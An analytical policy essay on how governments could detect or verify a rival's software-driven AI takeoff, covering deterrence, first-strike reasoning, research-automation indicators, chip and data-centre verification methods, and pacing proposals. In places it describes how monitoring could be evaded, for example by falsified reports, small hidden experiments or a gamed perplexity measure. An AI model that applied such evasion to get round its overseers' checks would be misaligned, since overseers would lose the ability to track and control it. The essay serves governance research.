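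Arnold argues that MAIM depends on a window in which rivals can detect progress and act on it, and that a fast takeoff could close the window before anyone had a clear picture. David Abecassis, another critic, has suggested that recursion could take days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also says that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. It makes an exception for an unexpected jump, such as one from a large algorithmic breakthrough, but says this would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

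A takeoff lasting months to years is a reasonable reading of the forecasts, but the warning time can be shorter than the takeoff. In Chan and colleagues' example, the takeoff lasts 17 months and gives at most five months of warning.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply to the complaint about visibility. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but say that these dangers come from the race itself. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence, and couldn't see how close it was, would be tempted to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. Their plan adds a series of escalating responses. States would begin with warnings and limited interference, and would say in advance which developments would bring a harsher response. A government facing a 39% chance of a takeoff would then have options between doing nothing and bombing a data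 centre.

This would reduce the harm from each mistake but not the number of mistakes. It could even increase that number, because Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's efforts to harden its projects and refuse transparency as confirmation of hostile intentions. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends that states harden, disperse and conceal their AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it. A state that followed this advice for purely defensive reasons would appear hostile to a rival that followed Hendrycks and Khoja's.

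*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a March 2025 commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, was an early critique of MAIM. The three researchers doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argued that a state that gave up its programme to avoid sabotage would lose the same thing as if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well carry on and hope. They also feared that each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia, because neither could tell when the dangerous moment had arrived, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

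Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is much easier, because leading developers depend on large, hot, expensive data centres, poorly protected software and fragile supply chains. These may be vulnerable, but if a takeoff ran on existing data centres, a rival would know what to attack but not whether it had a reason to attack.

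### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about what outsiders could see. They draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control is most likely to succeed when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Otherwise inspectors either can't tell what they are looking at or learn too many unrelated secrets.

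Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails on both counts, but they expect a superintelligence project to pass. It would need the largest data centres, filled with chips that outsiders could identify as AI chips, and no economy would depend on it until it succeeded. They conclude that such a project would be "incredibly difficult to reliably keep secret", because other states could see the construction.

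Vaynman and Volpe themselves were less hopeful about advanced AI. Their chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often work in the same way. This doesn't strictly contradict Katzke and Futerman, who make their claim only for superintelligence projects. But that claim depends on such projects being unusually large, and by 2026 the largest data centres were also commercial ones.

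Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that their argument would weaken if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the size of training runs. The second concession is serious because a software takeoff would produce better algorithms.

It also conflicts with another part of their case. They argue that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, because other states could keep up with gradual progress or intervene in time. They suggest that a feedback loop from automated AI research is one possible cause of such fast growth. So a project may be least visible from outside in the scenario where it is most dangerous.

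Another part of their argument survives this objection better. They say that verification doesn't have to be perfect, because the race is a trust dilemma: each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let q be the chance that the rival is holding back. Restraint is the better choice if

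10q > 2q + 1(1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. If a takeoff counts as racing, even the believer in software, who puts the chance of a takeoff at 9% after seeing no sign, should hold back. The chance that the rival is doing the same is 91%, far more than enough.

But in this illustration, holding back while a rival races is only one point worse than joining the race. That doesn't fit Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If the state left behind scored −100 instead of 0, holding back would make sense only if q were above about 93%. The undecided observer, at 95%, would still hold back, while the believer in software, at 91%, would race. Disagreement about the bottleneck could then by itself determine whether two otherwise similar governments cooperate.

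### How missed signs and false alarms lead to a first strike

A government considering an attack faces a similar calculation. In its simplest form, attacking looks worthwhile if

p × s × L > C

where p is the chance that a takeoff is under way, s is the chance that an attack would stop it, L is the loss if the takeoff succeeds and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Suppose that an attack would certainly work and that the loss would be ten times the cost. The government should then attack if p is above 10%. All three observers would attack after seeing a sign, including the believer in software, for whom the sign is more likely than not to be false.

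False alarms directly create pressure to strike, but a government can also face that pressure without any alarm if it knows it would probably miss the signs of a takeoff. With the same numbers, the believer in software is at 9% after seeing nothing, just below the point of attacking. If the loss were 20 times the cost, the threshold would fall to 5%. The believer in software would then attack a rival that had shown no sign of a takeoff, and the undecided observer would be on the borderline.

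Arnold describes a choice between waiting for clearer information and attacking before it is too late. A government that fears permanent domination may decide that even a war with its rival is the smaller risk. He also explains how this fear can reinforce itself. Each government knows that the other might attack if it suspected a breakthrough, so either government might strike first, even with nothing to hide, because it expects the other to suspect a breakthrough by mistake.

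Katzke and Futerman also find a dilemma in spying, the seemingly obvious way to reduce these errors. A rival that can spy on a superintelligence project may steal enough to keep pace, while one that can't may conclude that force is the only way left to stop the project.

The simple formula exaggerates the pressure to attack in some respects. If an attack had only a one in four chance of working, the threshold with a tenfold loss would rise from 10% to 40%. Only the believer in new hardware would then attack after seeing a sign, while the undecided observer, at 39%, would narrowly hold back. Mazarr's doubts about hitting hundreds of targets are therefore somewhat reassuring, though he presents them as a flaw in MAIM. The loss may also be smaller than governments fear. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI would not let any state safely invade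 a well-prepared nuclear power. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making AI systems and their infrastructure more resilient.

Some governments might see no reason to attack even if they expected to lose the race. Karl Mueller suggests in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that China might be content to let American companies win, then copy their work and try to put it to better use. It would then want to spy on American laboratories and would have little interest in destroying them. The Modern War Institute essay also notes, in discussing nuclear forces, that chronic uncertainty can encourage a first strike but can also discourage one, because an attacker can't be confident of success.

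Mueller argues that decision-makers' expectations about the rate of AI progress matter more for deterrence than the actual rate. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out the variables that shape the pressure for preventive military action. Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, takes from it that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Keeping leaders ignorant seems irresponsible, but a leader who fully understood what a takeoff could do would have a larger L in mind when looking at an ambiguous satellite image.

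### Would a slower takeoff be safer?

With a few more months, a government could check an alarm before acting on it. Suppose the believer in new hardware sees a sign, which raises the chance of a takeoff to 51%, and then makes a second, independent check that is as reliable as the first. Finding another sign would raise the chance to 91%, while finding nothing would lower it to 6%.

Missing a sign also matters less in a slow takeoff, because there will be others. If the rival released a model every six months and the tenfold speed-up took three years instead of 17 months, outsiders could test five releases before that point instead of two, and five are enough to see whether the pace is changing. The rival's lead would also grow more slowly, so each month of waiting would carry less risk.

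Mazarr expects a slow transition. He thinks superintelligence will emerge from a thousand small steps and arrive at different times in different fields, and that many of its benefits will take years to reach factories and armies. No single moment would offer a chance of total dominance, so none would call for an attack. He adds that, at the time he wrote, neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden shift.

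The point about factories and armies is good and applies to a takeoff of any speed. But small steps can follow one another very quickly, as the later doublings in Chan and colleagues' example do. Mazarr also accepts that governments might act rashly if they believed a sudden advantage was near, whether or not it was.

Sarah Kreps disagrees that slower is safer. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the long, ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives is the most dangerous, when states can't judge one another's abilities or intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that the danger is speed, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security.

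Kreps's case for speed depends on her stated assumption that the main governments can follow one another's progress through published test results, the scale of training and similar indicators. With that much transparency, a slow takeoff would be safer too, since governments would have both good evidence and time to use it. Her argument therefore supports openness more than it supports speed.

She is right, though, that time is of little use without good evidence. After seeing one sign, the believer in software puts the chance of a takeoff at 18%. A second check raises that to 31% if it finds another sign and lowers it to 16% if it doesn't. A government that takes this view could watch its rival for another year and still not know whether to worry.

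## What could reassure a rival if outside signs are not enough?

If software alone can drive a takeoff, the best evidence of one is in developers' internal records and in the calculations their chips perform. A rival can't count on seeing that evidence unless the developer or its government agrees to show it.

The evidence would have to be very good. An observer who thinks software alone is enough for a takeoff starts by giving one a 10% chance, and still gives it 9% after seeing no outside sign. A cooperative arrangement with the same 10% false-alarm rate would have to catch about 92% of takeoffs, in time to respond, to bring that figure below 1%.

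### Indicators of automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators for companies to track, including AI systems' scores on research tasks and lists of what those systems may do without human approval. The larger group behind the 17-month example, also led by Alan Chan, wants policymakers to consider making some reporting compulsory. It suggests that companies report the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of efficiency gains, and how they divide R&D spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The first two would help detect the start of a takeoff, and the third would help researchers estimate r and so judge how likely a takeoff is.

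AI's share of the research is the easiest of these figures to understand, but it could mislead a rival at the critical moment. AI might do nearly all the work while one remaining human task, such as setting the research direction, still slows the rest. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that automating this last task could greatly speed up progress but barely change the indicators.

A breakdown of a company's compute use would show rivals what is hardest to learn from outside. If a company spent a growing share of its compute on running AI for its own staff, and that use grew faster than its customers' use, automation would be a more likely explanation than business growth. But the share can stay constant while the automated workforce grows. Suppose a company always uses 12% of its R&D compute to run AIs that do research, and each one comes to need a tenth as much compute. The same amount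 of compute then runs ten times as many AI researchers, and the company still reports 12%.

Another proposed indicator is compute's share of R&D spending, which should rise as AI replaces staff. The share would hardly change in a takeoff on existing chips. Compute already made up 88% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute and salaries in 2024. Replacing every employee would raise the share only to 100%, and a company that kept its staff might show no change.

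Efficiency gains are the most direct measure of acceleration. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the indicator as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score. A year is too long for this purpose. In the 17-month example, the first yearly report would show about a 13-fold gain, compared with 6-fold at a steady pace. The second would arrive seven months after research had reached ten times its starting speed. Quarterly reports would do better:

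| Month of report | Efficiency gain over the past three months | Gain at a steady pace | Months until the tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 14 |
| 6 | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 11 |
| 9 | 2.0-fold | 1.6-fold | 8 |
| 12 | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 5 |
| 15 | 4.4-fold | 1.6-fold | 2 |

The ninth-month report is probably the first that would stand out. It would give a rival about eight months of warning, three more than the rival could get from models released every six months. Compiling and checking the figures would take some of that time. A precise measurement may also require a company to train extra models it has no other use for. The indicator covers only the cost of reaching a fixed score, so it could miss a rise in the best score any model can reach.

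### Who could check the figures?

Companies would collect most of this data themselves, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results or run the staff surveys. Chan and colleagues also propose placing auditors or supervisors inside certain companies. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has resident inspectors, and the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks.

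Such inspectors would inform the developer's own government, and a foreign government would learn only what that government passed on. A government that hoped to gain from a takeoff would have a strong reason to withhold or alter the figures. Washington and Beijing would probably both be unwilling to rely on auditors chosen by the other.

Suppose accurate reports would reveal every takeoff, but the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the other side would manage to falsify them. Outside signs would still expose a fifth of the takeoffs hidden this way, so 24 takeoffs in every 100 would go unnoticed. The chance of a takeoff after a reassuring report is then 24 ÷ (24 + 810), or 2.9%, down from 9%. All of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility of cheating.

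Companies have their own reasons to resist disclosing how they divide their compute. This information reveals how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate the indicator as highly sensitive. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps as a total for the whole industry. A total would protect the companies but give a rival little reassurance. If one of five equally large companies moved half its compute to automated research, the share of the industry's compute used for that research would rise by only ten percentage points.

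Harack and colleagues describe the wider problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, because a state may believe that the openness it needs to prove its good behaviour also makes it less safe. For a government that expected to be ahead, this openness would show its rival the size of its lead.

### Checking what declared data centres compute

A rival would depend less on anyone's word if it could check the calculations run on the other side's chips. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. Baker and colleagues divide verification at a declared data centre into three checks: whether the chips did what the developer declared, whether that work followed the rules, and whether the chips did anything else. Finding undeclared data centres is a separate task from these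 checks.

In the scheme that Harack and colleagues outline, a check would go roughly like this:

1. Equipment in the developer's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of data, including code and models. This is a short string that fixes the content without revealing it. If the developer later altered the data, the string would no longer match.
2. The inspecting side selects some of these strings, and the developer sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard.
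3. Computers there confirm that the data match the strings and test whether the work followed the rules. They can also repeat part of a calculation to see whether it gives the declared result. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Inspectors would not have to examine everything. If a fraction p of the records is false, then k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

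In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give an example in which 3,200 checks would detect false reporting with 96% confidence if 0.1% of records were false. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much data the site handles.

Their paper proposes a device that would produce such strings for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Optical splitters would let the developer confirm that inspectors receive only the strings, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

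The device is meant to stop a developer from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it would not directly prevent the work. This is a serious gap in a software takeoff, because a better model could start work on its successor without leaving the building. Cankaya and colleagues say that additional taps on the connections inside the data centre could capture the calculations more directly.

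Electrical sensors could check for undeclared work without reading any data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of an idle chip and of a chip running a finished model, with no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in one of five ways. When hidden training alternated with permitted work, the program detected all 188 episodes, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

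These results are impressive for a small test, but the program depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment also used a small model and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

For detecting a takeoff, the sensor's larger limitation is which kinds of computing it can tell apart. It could show that a site declared for serving customers was not secretly training models, which would be useful because many experiments involve training, as does building a better model. But a leading developer trains models all the time and would declare that training. Kimpson also didn't test whether current can distinguish a model answering a customer from one doing AI research. The difference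 may exist only in the text the model reads and writes, so inspectors would need some way to examine that text, which is among a company's most sensitive data.

Rented chips need a different check, because their owner may not know what they are for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that use cloud companies' logs and bills to calculate how much compute each customer has received:

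compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

If 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 calculations a second, run at 40% of that speed for 30 days, they perform about 10^25 calculations. Cloud companies would probably have to share their records, because a customer could otherwise split its work among several of them. An audit of those records would help a state learn who controls the compute at a shared site, but not whether the customer is using it for automated research.

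### Small experiments and margins of error

Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Smaller jobs can fall within the margin of error, particularly if inspectors rely on sensors outside the chips. If inspectors could account for 95% of the computing at Colossus 2, the other 5% would be equivalent to about 55,000 H100s. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue would have needed no more than eight H100s, so a developer could run many useful experiments on the computing that inspectors couldn't account for.

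A software takeoff would also make the gap matter more over time. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, those 55,000 chips could do what 550,000 did before. Baker and colleagues accept that checks from outside the chips suit situations where a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable, probably the early stages of an agreement.

Inspectors would also need a rule or declaration to check against. Rules on AI usually concern the training or release of powerful models, and a takeoff could proceed through thousands of modest experiments that break none of them. Baker and colleagues mention rules on compute-intensive experiments as a way to gain time, though one with substantial drawbacks. A less ambitious agreement could require each side only to declare how much compute it gives to AI-run research. Checks on workloads would make that figure much harder to fake, though they would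 miss undeclared research small enough to fall within the margin of error.

### How much of this exists?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible now. The table combines that rating with Baker and colleagues' assessments of the other methods.

| Method | What it could show about a takeoff | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has, and whether anyone has tampered with monitoring equipment | Possible now, but labour-intensive and not continuous |
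| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | How much research AI does and how fast progress is | Possible with little preparation, but of unclear reliability |
| Electrical sensors | Whether chips do more work than the developer declares, or a different kind | Needs further research, and perhaps a sensor for every chip |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
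| Security features in AI chips | Which model, code and data produced a result | Some features exist, but they are probably hackable |

Interviews, which are among the first methods to be ready, have an advantage over sensors because an inspector can ask a researcher directly whether progress has sped up. But the researcher may lie, and a takeoff would leave fewer people to ask. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require AIs that do engineering work to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove that training, but somebody would then know it had been removed.

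In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. They thought some devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. On whether states could detect computational emergencies, they answered "no" at the time and "maybe" after five years. A takeoff may be closer to this case, since the rival wants to know whether something dangerous has started, even if it breaks no rule.

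If that effort began at the end of 2026, it would finish in late 2031, more than three years after OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. Funding so far has also been small compared with the cost of a data centre, which is about $38 billion per gigawatt. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and another $2–10 million expected from a 2025 funding announcement for hardware mechanisms, only some of which are for verification.

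Researchers who assessed chip features, taps and sensors found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect developers to be able to get around these measures until research has advanced substantially. The most demanding standard described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Its proposers called it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

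Even a working verification system might report too late. Harack and colleagues note that states may want checks to lag behind the work, so that inspectors don't handle a developer's newest secrets. A three-month delay would hardly matter for a rule on yearly totals. But a rival that hoped to act on the ninth-month figures in the 17-month example would have five months of warning instead of eight.

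### Limits on the pace of progress

Transparency would at best tell a rival that a takeoff had begun, whereas a limit on the pace of progress would aim to give everyone time to react. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. Amodo hosted the chip for Kimpson's experiment, so it has an interest in this kind of work.

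Chan and colleagues list limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period as an option for policymakers. Officials would need a way to measure capability to apply such a limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise says that governments checking an agreement would need to know where a state's chips are, how the state uses them, and what the AIs trained on them can do.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

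Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)]

where N is the number of tokens in the text and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so lower is better.

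This measure would suit the neutral data centre. Inspectors could test a model there on text its developer had never seen, and they would need to release only one number. But that number would describe only the model the developer handed over.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This last objection is especially important for a software takeoff, because a developer that had reached the perplexity limit could keep training its model on research tasks with checkable answers, which could make it much better at AI research without making it better at predicting text.

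Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to limit the feedback loop directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposed legislation would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

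The wait would put a minimum on what Ord calls the generation time. Suppose "much stronger" means twice the software quality, and each doubling depends on using the previous model. Software could then double at most four to six times a year, compared with 2.7 times at the recent pace. That would make progress at most about 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as now, ruling out the tenfold speed-up. But if "much stronger" meant ten times the quality, the same wait would allow four to six tenfold gains a year and so would barely limit progress.

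Developers could also weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a much stronger model, or by making an approved model cheaper to run and running more copies. A 60- to 90-day wait would help a rival only if it learned of the new model soon after the developer finished it. Evaluators inside the company could record that date, but under an American law they would answer to the American government.

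The politics were also unsettled. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

An international agreement would have to bind both sides and give each a reason to comply. Chan and colleagues cite *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, among works on tools for verifying agreements that pace AI progress. They cite it again when recommending that states clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. A threat to respond is more credible, and less likely to lead to a mistaken attack, if each state can check what the other is doing. Without a planned response, a state could detect a violation but would have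 no agreed way to stop it.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help with false alarms, because a government could ask about worrying signs before acting on them. But the rival would choose what to say, and a successful takeoff might involve no incident to report.

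Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI, so a state could keep to it fully during a takeoff.

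In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks come closest to what a worried rival would need, but they were still only a proposal. None of these three initiatives had yet given Washington or Beijing a way to verify how fast the other's AI research was moving.
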